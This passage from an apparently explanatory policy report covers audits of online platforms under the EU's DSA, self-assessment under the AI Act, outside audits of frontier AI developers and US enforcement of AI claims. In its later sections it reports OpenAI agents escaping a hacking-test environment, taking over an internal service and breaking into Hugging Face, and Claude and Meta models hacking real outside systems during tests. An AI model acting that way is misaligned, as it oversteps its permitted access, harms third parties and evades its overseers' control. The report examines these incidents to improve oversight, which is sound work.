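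The duties on systemic risk are potentially the most important, because a platform can meet the duty to explain its recommendations and still recommend harmful material. They are also the vaguest. In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) reviewed the first 19 audits, 17 of them by EY, Deloitte or KPMG, and found that auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented a process for assessing risks. Three auditors, for example, recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs a risk assessment, but did not say whether any particular feature should have had one.

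Auditors can check even a fairly concrete duty inconsistently. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared audits of eight platforms' duty to let users declare that a post is advertising. The auditors interpreted the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour, but all eight platforms passed.

### What X's auditors had concluded

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the Digital Services Act (DSA). *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes breaches of three duties. Two firms had already audited X, so their conclusions can be compared with the Commission's. FTI Consulting's report, published as X's *Independent Audit* (2024), covers the year to August 2024. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers the next ten months.

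| Duty that X breached | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Not to deceive users through the design of the site (Article 25(1)) | Negative | No conclusion |
| To keep a usable public archive of advertisements (Article 39) | Positive on what the archive contains; positive with comments on the rest | No conclusion |
| To give researchers access to public data (Article 40(12)) | Positive | No conclusion |

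FTI reached the right conclusion on the first duty, but apparently for a different reason than the Commission. The Commission objected that X sold its blue checkmark to anyone who paid, when the checkmark had once meant that the company had verified the account. FTI's staff tried the site, including its paid subscriptions, and saw nothing obviously deceptive. They gave a negative conclusion because X had no proper procedure for catching manipulative designs and its representatives couldn't explain what they looked for. The published text on this duty, which is partly redacted, never mentions the checkmark.

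FTI judged X compliant overall on its advertising archive, even though FTI's testers couldn't get the archive's interface for automated searches to work. They received an error message, and X's instructions didn't explain how to fill in one of the required fields. FTI wrote that it couldn't reach reasonable assurance on this element. FTI also concluded that the archive contained everything the law required, but the Commission found that the archive left out the content and topic of advertisements and who had paid for them.

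FTI's positive conclusion on researchers' access is harder to defend. FTI relied partly on a written statement from X about how it would respond to requests from regulators, and added that no regulator had yet made one. But X owes this duty to researchers, whether or not a regulator makes a request. The same wording appears under neighbouring duties, where it makes sense. FTI did look at some researchers' applications and saw no unreasonable refusals. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) reports that the Commission found researchers could no longer collect the data independently and that X's procedure for granting access was full of obstacles.

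On 12 July 2024, six weeks before the audit ended, the Commission had also announced its preliminary view that X was breaching these three duties. FTI was free to disagree, but it needed stronger evidence than a statement from X to do so convincingly.

### Auditors who withheld an opinion

FTI was nonetheless the toughest auditor of the first year, and the only one to give any platform a negative conclusion on systemic risk. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on its systemic risk duties, citing the Commission's open investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then hired BDO.

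BDO considered 75 duties for X. It gave 51 a positive conclusion, with or without comments, and withheld a conclusion on ten that the Commission was already investigating. BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold conclusions in many such cases. On the other 14 duties, BDO reviewed only the design of X's procedures, because X reported that no relevant events had occurred. These included the duty to suspend users who often post manifestly illegal content. A year earlier, FTI had found a zero in X's figures for action against such content, which it thought suggested an error.

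There is a reasonable argument for withholding a conclusion, since the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen or may interpret a new law differently, and the auditor could face legal trouble if the two disagree. But the Commission's investigation didn't prevent BDO from searching the advertising archive or asking researchers about their applications. Investigations can also last for years. The Commission was still investigating X's handling of systemic risk after two years. This policy therefore leaves duties unaudited where someone already suspects a breach.

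In the first year, auditors also gave no opinion on whether AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had met their main duties concerning systemic risk. The Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products (Stan, *AliExpress fine*, 2026). The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) followed on 3 December, with the preliminary view that Meta did too little to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, including some that used AI to impersonate public figures. Meta can still contest this. In both cases, the first-year auditors had neither wrongly passed the platform on systemic risk nor warned anyone of a problem.

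Audit conclusions became more favourable between the first and second years, with positive ones rising from 72% to 79% and negative ones falling from 11% to 6% (KPMG, 2026). The platforms may well have corrected some faults. But KPMG audits some of these platforms itself, and the figures would also improve if a platform replaced a strict auditor or if auditors withheld conclusions that would have been negative.

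A platform can ignore its auditor more easily than it can ignore the Commission. It may reject an auditor's recommendation as long as it publishes its reasons, as X did. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover and order it to change. Temu, a shopping platform, was fined €200 million and then had to produce an action plan, which the Commission accepted in October 2026, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026).

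### Self-assessment under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a "conformity assessment", a check done before a high-risk system goes on sale to confirm that it complies with the law. This duty falls mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. A retailer that rents hiring software would not normally have to do the assessment, but it would have other duties, such as following the provider's instructions and having a competent person oversee the system.

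Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems, including software for hiring, education and deciding who gets credit or public benefits, assess their own compliance. A hiring-software vendor would check its own design, documents and quality controls against the Act, sign a declaration and register the system in an EU database. No outsider has to examine the software first. New York City does require an independent auditor for hiring software, but only to calculate impact ratios.

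Biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, get stricter treatment. The provider may assess its own system only if it has fully applied official technical standards or specifications that cover the Act's requirements. Otherwise, a "notified body", an outside organisation that a national authority has approved, must assess the system. When police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public authority acts as the notified body.

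AI in products already covered by safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts, generally goes through the product's existing assessment procedure. If a hospital scanner already needs approval from a notified body, that body also considers the AI. If the law lets the manufacturer certify a simple product itself, the AI may not need an outside check either. The provider usually chooses and pays the notified body, so the problem of auditors depending on their clients remains, although national authorities supervise these bodies.

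None of this applies yet. The rules for stand-alone systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an EU amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was that companies did not yet have the standards they needed, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

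That is a fair reason, because a vendor can't usefully assess itself against a requirement that nobody has spelled out. But job applicants will wait another 16 months for a protection that will still depend heavily on vendors' honesty and competence. The ICO's audits found that some vendors misunderstood their basic role under a data-protection law that had applied for more than five years, so some will probably misjudge their compliance with a newer and more technical law.

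### What regulators found that auditors missed

The regulators had more time for each question. FTI spent just over five months assessing X's compliance with dozens of duties, while the Commission took nearly two years to reach a decision on three. Most auditors could not afford to spend that long on each duty, and a company would not want to pay for it, but an audit could cover a few important duties thoroughly each year and check the rest lightly.

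The private auditors and the regulators also examined different things. PwC examined whether Facebook's privacy controls worked, while the FTC examined what users had been led to believe. The outside testers of the British recruitment database measured bias on artificial data, while the ICO looked at what recruiters could do with the real product. The private checks may have been competent within their scope, but they did not cover the conduct that the regulators objected to.

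An auditor could do some of this without legal powers. FTI could have contacted researchers whom X had refused, or given more weight to the failed test of the advertising archive. But a company can withhold documents from an auditor it has hired, and FTI reported that X's claims of commercial and legal privilege had limited its evidence in some areas. A regulator can compel a company to hand over many of those documents and penalise it for misleading answers.

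The comparison is somewhat unfair to the auditors, because a fault is much easier to find when someone has already pointed to it. The FTC began its investigation after journalists had exposed Cambridge Analytica, and the European Commission chose X because it already suspected breaches. Nobody has rechecked a random sample of DSA audits, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution reports, so X's case can't show how often these auditors wrongly pass a platform.

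The ICO's audits are a better guide to what a regulator can find without a scandal to investigate. The companies took part voluntarily, and the ICO's staff used ordinary methods, mainly reading documents and talking to people. The staff still found unlawful or doubtful practices that vendors had apparently treated as normal. But the ICO didn't depend on the vendors for fees, and vendors that disliked its conclusions couldn't switch to another regulator.

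## Outside audits of the largest AI developers

A retailer that builds a chatbot on a rented language model can test the chatbot, but it has to take the developer's word for how the developer trained the model, which dangerous abilities turned up in tests, and how well the model is guarded against theft. Thousands of deployers rent models from the same few companies, so one false claim can mislead all of them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit of a company that builds on such a model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too.

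The largest developers also deploy their own models. They sell chatbots and agents to the public, and their staff use models that the company may never release. Those internal models can have wider permissions than the public products, and outsiders may not know they exist. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model carried out most of a break-in at another company.

### Who tests the models, and on what terms

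Brundage and colleagues reviewed how outside assessment worked at the end of 2025. A few specialised groups did most of it, including METR, Apollo Research (which mainly tests for deception), SecureBio (which covers biological risks) and Irregular (which builds hacking tests). Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested models before release. The specialised groups and government institutes together probably employed only a few hundred people full-time on this work.

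An assessment usually begins with a private contract that sets the scope, the access and what the assessor may publish. The developer gives the assessor an early version of the model, normally through the same kind of connection that paying customers use. The assessor often has only days to test it, and seldom more than a few weeks. During testing, the developer may limit how many questions the assessor can send, or update the model, which can make earlier results useless. Assessors rarely see training data, the model's full reasoning or the developer's internal documents.

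Developers typically publish the results in a system card, the document released with a new model, so they largely control what the public learns. Some cards don't name the assessor or explain the method, and Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them.

Many of these assessors are non-profits, and some may take no fee, but they still depend on the companies they examine, because a group that publishes an embarrassing result may not get early access to the next model. They therefore face much the same pressure as an auditor who fears losing a client.

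The work has still been useful. The British and American institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Some assessors have also seen much more than customers do. METR says that when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage people's work, it received the unredacted report, a critical review by Anthropic's own staff and sample data from earlier tests. METR could then tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable, which people who saw only the redacted report could not judge.

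Most assessments cover what a model can do, such as helping someone make a weapon or hack a network, and increasingly whether it tends to deceive. Few cover how the company makes decisions. An exception is the pilot in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), which assessed Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI as companies, examining the risk that AI agents working inside these firms would act against their developers' intentions.

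### The industry's case for keeping control

Developers generally accept outside tests but want to decide when and how to use them. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, writes in its report on third-party assessments that these can complement internal safety work but do not replace it. It points out that internal teams know their systems best, that few outside organisations are qualified, and that without technical standards, different assessors' results are hard to compare.

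The Forum describes three roles for outsiders. They can confirm a developer's results by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning. They can try methods of their own, including attacks on the model's safeguards. Or they can supply expertise and staff the developer lacks, for example by designing a specialised test. This third role may make the model safer, but it isn't assurance, because the outsider isn't checking anyone's claim. An outside firm named in a system card may have played any of these roles, so it's worth finding out which.

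The Forum is surely right that an outside assessor with two weeks can't do the work of a permanent safety team. It is less convincing when it says developers should bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". That may be a good way to do research, but a developer with a questionable model could always decide that an outside test wouldn't be meaningful yet. The Forum's report expressly excludes assessments of legal compliance, where the company would not normally choose the timing or depth.

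### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an outside check proves. The dates in the table are estimates they made in January 2026.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor could conclude | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system for a few weeks or months, with some filters off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | "We found no evidence in three weeks that the system can reliably help with new cyberattacks" | Yes, and assessors have done a few |
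| AAL-2, moderate | Parts of the models' inner workings, safety documents, some logs and staff from several departments, over months | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | "We repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules" | By mid-2026, with investment in methods and in protecting secrets |
| AAL-3, high | All models, training data and major decisions, over years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | "The company has made no undisclosed training run above the agreed size" | Uncertain; early 2027 at best |
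| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, computer hardware and surprise inspections, continuously | Little beyond well-studied cryptography | "The company has kept the agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat" | Uncertain; late 2027 at best |

The levels indicate how confident the auditor is in its findings, so a company could do badly at any of them. An AAL-3 audit, for example, might show with little doubt that a developer's safeguards are poor. Audits at the two lower levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to catch planned deception, so the audits possible now offer little help to a customer who suspects a developer of lying. Brundage and colleagues accept that AAL-1 wouldn't count as an audit under some other professions' standards.

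They recommend AAL-1 for every developer near the frontier and, fairly soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced. They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and that the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. Those are small sums for a company with revenue in the billions, though its senior engineers' time may be harder to spare.

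Some advocates of outside audits worry mainly that an accurate audit of one product could give a misleading picture of the company. The public chatbot may have good filters while a more capable model runs inside the firm with fewer controls. Or the auditor may test a model alone, when the danger comes from connecting it to other software. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and the people who decide what to release.

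Many of the paper's writers work for organisations that assess AI models, insure AI or promote audits, so they would benefit if auditing became more common. This is a reason to be cautious about how much auditing they recommend. It matters less for their account of current practice, because that account is unflattering to their own field.

### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the first American law to require yearly outside audits of large AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported it, according to Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*

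The audit rule covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Computing power is easier to measure than danger, but the two are only loosely related. As developers learn to get more out of less computing, a very capable model could fall below the computing threshold. The law's main safety duties would then not apply to that model, even if its developer also had larger ones. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues define frontier models by their capabilities.

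From 1 January 2028, each covered company must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it handles catastrophic risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

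In the framework, the company must explain, among other things, how it sets danger thresholds, reduces risks, protects its model weights and manages models it uses internally. Every year an auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with these duties and with related ones, such as publishing safety information when it releases a model. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge have real power. As worded, the law doesn't extend the audit to its separate section on serious incidents, which companies must report to the state within 72 hours.

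The company chooses and pays its auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither can have a financial interest in the other. The law doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether an accounting firm could audit a developer that also buys its consulting services. Illinois has no register of approved auditors like the one California plans.

Auditors will get access to everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may require them to read sensitive documents on its premises and bar them from taking notes. These restrictions are a fair precaution against theft of trade secrets, but an auditor who can't keep copies will find it harder to defend a critical finding later.

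Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy. The company must explain its redactions as far as it safely can. The auditor doesn't have to say whether the redactions hide anything important, though METR has done so in its own reviews.

Only the Illinois attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Still, a company that breaks its own framework can face a financial penalty in Illinois, whereas an employer in New York City can publish a bias audit with terrible results and still comply with the audit law.

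Auditors may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. Malackowski and Malackowski write that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist. There are about 18 months between signing and the start date to create one. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that companies do a trial audit first, which would also let new auditors practise before the public depends on them. The signatories of September's White House accord have promised outside audits even sooner.

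If the federal government adopts rules that Illinois designates as substantially equivalent or stricter, including on independent audits, developers could comply with those rules instead of undergoing the Illinois audit.

### A weak framework, faithfully followed

Suppose a developer's framework lets staff use a model internally unless it succeeds at 90% or more of a set of hacking tasks. A new model succeeds at 85%, so staff start using it. An Illinois auditor could confirm that the developer ran the test, calculated the score correctly and followed its rule. But even if 90% is a reckless threshold, the developer has complied, because the law requires it to describe how it sets thresholds but doesn't specify what they should be.

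The auditor could fault a framework that leaves out a required subject, or a company that doesn't follow its own framework. After finding a material breach, the auditor must also recommend improvements, but the law requires this only for how the company ensures compliance. Auditors of large online platforms in Europe had a similar task and mostly checked whether a process for assessing risks existed.

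The penalties may even encourage vague frameworks, because a promise to "weigh the results carefully" is much harder to break than a promise to stop any model scoring above 90%. Before Illinois acted, Brundage and colleagues had already found that developers' policies often set very high thresholds for unacceptable risk and make vague claims about their safeguards, which leaves outsiders with little to verify.

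The audit could do more, because the framework must say how the company incorporates recognised standards and industry best practice. If a respected standard eventually sets the threshold at 50%, an auditor could examine the company's explanation for using 90%. The law also doesn't stop an auditor from criticising a threshold in the published report, although a company that picks its own auditor would probably not rehire one that did. Because the framework is published, independent researchers can compare it with those of other companies and judge the threshold without inside access. The auditor can tell them whether the company keeps to it.

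Cooley, a law firm that advises developers, warns that audit reports may guide regulators and become evidence in lawsuits. It advises clients to consider legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers confidential. If companies use privilege widely, auditors may have trouble seeing the frankest discussions of risk.

### Outside evaluation under the EU code

The EU has a voluntary code of practice for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. A company that signs and complies is presumed to meet the EU's AI Act. Signatories must have independent outsiders evaluate their most advanced models, including after release. According to Brundage and colleagues, many developers had signed by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not.

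The European evaluator tests a model for dangers, while the Illinois auditor checks whether a company has done what the law and its own framework require. In the hacking example, a European evaluator could report that the model is dangerous at 85%, even though the company had followed its rule. An Illinois auditor could report that a company skipped a required test, even if the model is harmless. A developer that operates in both places will need both kinds of check.

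The European duty applies only as far as a company can find qualified assessors, and there are so few that a company could plausibly say it found none. Illinois makes no allowance for a shortage. Because companies change their models constantly, the European code also has criteria for deciding when a model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one, so that scarce assessors needn't start again after every small update.

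The code also covers more kinds of harm. Brundage and colleagues find that it partly covers problems such as emotional dependence on chatbots and encouragement of self-harm, which the California and New York laws on frontier models leave out. Illinois copied much of those laws, and its definition of catastrophic risk leaves these problems out too. A developer could pass its Illinois audit while its chatbot was harming individual teenagers or employers were using its model to reject applicants unfairly.

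### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran the tests in a closed environment with some safeguards off, to measure the models' full ability. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently looking for material to help them with the tests.

OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble two months earlier. Its technical report gives this sequence:

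- **Late May:** An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Staff trace the activity to a hacking test but advise that there is no need to stop it.
- **5 July:** After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over an internal software service. They shut it down and make repairs, and the hacking tests resume on 7 July.
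- **11 to 13 July:** Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the break-in.
- **19 and 20 July:** OpenAI detects suspicious activity and then connects it with Hugging Face. It tells the public on 21 July.

Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, noticed it before OpenAI did. It had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood why the message board mattered.

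METR's pilot earlier in the year had covered a closely related risk at OpenAI, that agents inside the company might act against its intentions. But it took place in February and March, before the first signs of trouble in OpenAI's account. Outside assessors often test whether a model can hack, but they test much less often whether the developer could contain it or would respond properly to an alarm. A good score for a model's behaviour would have been little help in understanding why staff let the test continue on 27 June. An auditor of the whole company could have asked who had the authority to stop a test and whether alarms reached them.

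Outsiders contributed more after OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the investigators found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, while earlier accounts had suggested one or two. About 1,200 agents had used the message board.

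The investigators stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They had less control over the investigation's scope. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes that OpenAI defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July, though Redwood Research's copy of the report (2026) lists dates from 26 June. An investigation into why the company responded so late would have had to go back further, to May, when OpenAI's staff first saw what the agents were doing.

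Even if Illinois's law had been in force, it might not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. Most of its categories of serious incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. One covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could have disputed whether the break-in met that condition, and the dispute could have outlasted the 72-hour reporting deadline.

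### Anthropic looked because OpenAI had

Anthropic began reviewing its own hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. By the next day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of outside organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest dated from April. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach by the end of July hadn't noticed the break-ins.

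An outside firm, Irregular, was already involved and had built the test environments. A misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic left the environments connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were not. Neither company knew until the July review. The case shows why an outside assessor's role matters. Irregular had helped Anthropic measure hacking ability, but nobody seems to have been responsible for checking that the tests themselves were safe.

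Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records and missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across the missing records in August while gathering material for METR, which was to investigate the first three incidents. A wider scan of 481 million records then found no other case as serious. The discovery of the fourth incident is a small example of how an outside investigation can help before it begins, because the company has to organize its records.

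Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September, after more analysis, it concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless. It said its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and that it had never tested a model in a situation quite like this one. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction. A customer who read only the July account would have thought better of the models than the evidence warranted.

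METR's agreement with Anthropic was broader than the six-day visit to OpenAI. It initially ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and gave METR records from outside the period of the incidents. Employees could share confidential information with the investigators. This access was close to AAL-2 in some respects, though METR was to examine particular incidents rather than the whole company.

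Anthropic also mentions a separate incident that an outside assessor, the UK AI Security Institute, did report while testing Claude Mythos 5, one of the models in the July disclosure. Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Three large developers reported similar failures within weeks, after one victim, Hugging Face, had gone public. It seems unlikely that all three would have looked so hard, or so soon, without that disclosure.

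## What follows when a company fails or breaks its word

A company that fails an audit loses nothing unless somebody acts on the result. In Gujarat, more truthful audits reduced pollution mainly at plants that risked closure or the loss of their electricity. New York City's audit law sets no penalty for a bad result. Regulators, courts, insurers and customers can all impose consequences for failure, though in different ways and with mixed success.

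### The expected cost of a breach

A company that thinks only about money will break a rule if it gains more than it expects to lose. A penalty therefore deters it only if

chance of getting caught × size of the penalty > gain from the breach.

Suppose a vendor saves $20,000 a year by skipping an audit and has a one in ten chance of getting caught. On average, skipping the audit saves the vendor money unless the penalty is at least $200,000.

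New York City's law falls well short of this. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations where the city's agency had found one. If the agency catches one breach in 17 and fines the company $1,500, the expected cost per violation is $1,500 ÷ 17, or about $88, far less than the cost of an audit. At the same odds, even Illinois's maximum of $1 million for a first violation would cost a company only about $59,000 on average.

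The $88 estimate is very rough. Nobody has proved that the 17 were violations, and an agency that spots a problem doesn't always impose a fine. A first violation costs at most $500, which would lower the estimate to $29. The one-in-17 odds come from companies that had published an audit, and an employer that published nothing probably ran a smaller risk. But each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation. An employer that used one for a year could in theory owe $546,500 ($500 for the first day and $1,500 for each of the other 364), which at the same odds comes to about $32,000. The calculation also leaves out lawsuits, bad publicity and the managers who would obey the law anyway.

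If the expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of detection, doubling either one has the same effect. But a company can't pay more than it has, so raising the fine beyond that amount adds no deterrence.

### When an advertisement becomes enforceable

If a vendor says that its software is unbiased but lacks good evidence, the FTC can treat the statement as deceptive, even though no American law requires the vendor to make it. The FTC can do this without a special law about AI and without proving that the software discriminated against anyone.

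IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, claimed its product had "zero gender or racial bias" and one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for either claim. IntelliVision had also said it trained the software on millions of faces, when it had used images of about 100,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*. Under the final order of January 2025, IntelliVision may not claim that its software is accurate or unbiased unless it has competent and reliable tests to support the claim. The order lasts 20 years, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*.

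The order gives IntelliVision a reason to test its software only if it wants to keep advertising the results. It can still sell the same product with the same error rates if it stops making the claims.

Texas used a similar law against Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised an error rate of under 1 in 100,000, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Generative AI Healthcare Company Settles with Texas AG over Product Safety*. A tester would need about 300,000 independent cases without a single failure to support that figure. The state's attorney general called the company's figures "likely inaccurate", while Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures, Healthcare Dive reported.

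The September 2024 settlement was the first by a state attorney general over deceptive marketing of AI software, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. Pieces paid nothing but accepted stricter requirements for future marketing. Because the case settled, no court established the true error rate, which is what a hospital would most like to know.

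DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 cases that the FTC brought over false or unsupported claims about AI from 2024 to May 2026. Seven of the latest eight concerned claims made to other businesses. Such cases help deployers, who are often the customers a vendor has misled, more than they help a rejected job applicant, who never saw the vendor's marketing claims.

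The sums vary enormously, as these four cases show:

| Company | What it claimed | What the FTC alleged | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelliVision | Facial recognition without bias | No adequate evidence | None |
| Workado | Reliable detection of AI-written text of many kinds | A model trained mainly to judge academic writing | None |
| Cox Media Group and two marketing firms | AI that chose advertisements by listening to conversations near smart devices | No listening at all, only resold email lists | $930,000 |
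| Air AI | Large earnings for small businesses, with refund guarantees | Unsupported earnings claims and false guarantees | $50,000 of an $18 million judgment |

The FTC (2026) finalized the Cox orders in August. According to CFO Dive, Air AI's operators will pay less than 0.3% of the judgment against them because they can't afford the rest, but they lose the right to sell business opportunities.

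The FTC often has trouble getting any money from a company that deceives people. If the company has broken only the general ban on deception and won't settle, the FTC must first win an order in its own administrative process and then file a second case in federal court, according to DLA Piper. A company that breaks an existing order faces a much greater financial risk, because it can owe more than $50,000 for each violation. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle a charge that it had broken an existing order.

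The FTC has become less willing to act on anything except deception. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, the agency had to review old investigations and orders that might burden innovation (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). In December 2025 the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The agency objected that the original complaint had never alleged that Rytr itself deceived anyone or knew that its users would.

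The FTC also published a proposed policy in July 2026 under which a company may be deceiving its customers if it steers an AI system away from accurate answers for undisclosed reasons. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports a warning that this could include changes made to comply with laws in Colorado and other states. Since the FTC accepts prominent disclosure, a vendor that adjusts its scores to reduce a gap between groups would be safer telling customers so clearly.

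Deception law is easiest to enforce against precise claims, so it can discourage companies from making them. The claim of "zero bias" led to a 20-year order, and the company would probably have faced no action if it had said "we are committed to fairness" instead. The FTC could also act on a precise claim about a pledge. If a signatory of September's White House accord announced that an outside auditor had tested its controls when none had, the FTC would have a clear false statement to pursue.

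### A recognised framework as a defence

Some legislators have tried to reward good practice by giving legal protection to companies that follow a recognised framework, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The argument in favour is that a small employer can't predict what a court will consider reasonable, but it can follow a published list of steps, and the promise of protection gives it a reason to pay for them. It may also look harder for problems if finding one doesn't automatically create evidence against it. Some employers in New York apparently had the opposite incentive, and kept their audits private.

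Critics of a framework defence can point to American job discrimination cases. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), the sociologist Lauren Edelman and colleagues analysed 1,024 federal decisions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly took the existence of policies such as grievance procedures as a sign that an employer had not discriminated, often without asking whether the policies worked. A framework defence could write the same mistake into law, especially if the framework covers management but sets no limit on bias.

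Texas has had a defence of this kind since January 2026. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a company escapes liability if it discovers a violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. It doesn't need the framework if it found the violation through testing. Greenberg Traurig describes the defence more broadly, listing substantial compliance with a framework as a defence in its own right, but under the statute a company that adopted a framework and never looked for violations would not seem to qualify.

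The statute doesn't mention certificates. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might help show that a company followed a recognised framework, but a court would have to decide whether it does. The defence also doesn't expressly require the company to fix what it found, though a company that discovered bias and left it alone would give the state better evidence that the discrimination was intentional.

The Texas law's section on discrimination prohibits only developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A large gap between groups does not by itself prove intent, so an impact ratio of 0.5 would not establish a violation.

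Most companies may never need the defence, because only the attorney general can sue and must first give the company 60 days to correct the problem. A company that corrects it, documents how and changes its policies to prevent a repeat pays no penalty. The penalty for a first detection in the deterrence formula is then zero, so a company loses little by waiting for the attorney general's notice before it acts. Supporters could reply that a quick repair helps future applicants more than years of litigation would, though it does nothing for applicants the software has already rejected.

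Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required deployers to take reasonable care, and would have let them demonstrate it with a risk programme based on NIST's framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The state repealed that law in May 2026, before it took effect, and its replacement has neither the duty of care nor the defence based on a risk programme.

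Under the Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), complying with the bill does not excuse breaking any other law. An employer can therefore follow all of the bill's rules and still lose a discrimination case. The bill applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

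When software materially influences a rejection, the employer must tell the applicant within 30 days what part the software played. The applicant can then ask to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the decision. The notice could raise the chance of catching a breach, since applicants who know that software was involved have a reason to complain.

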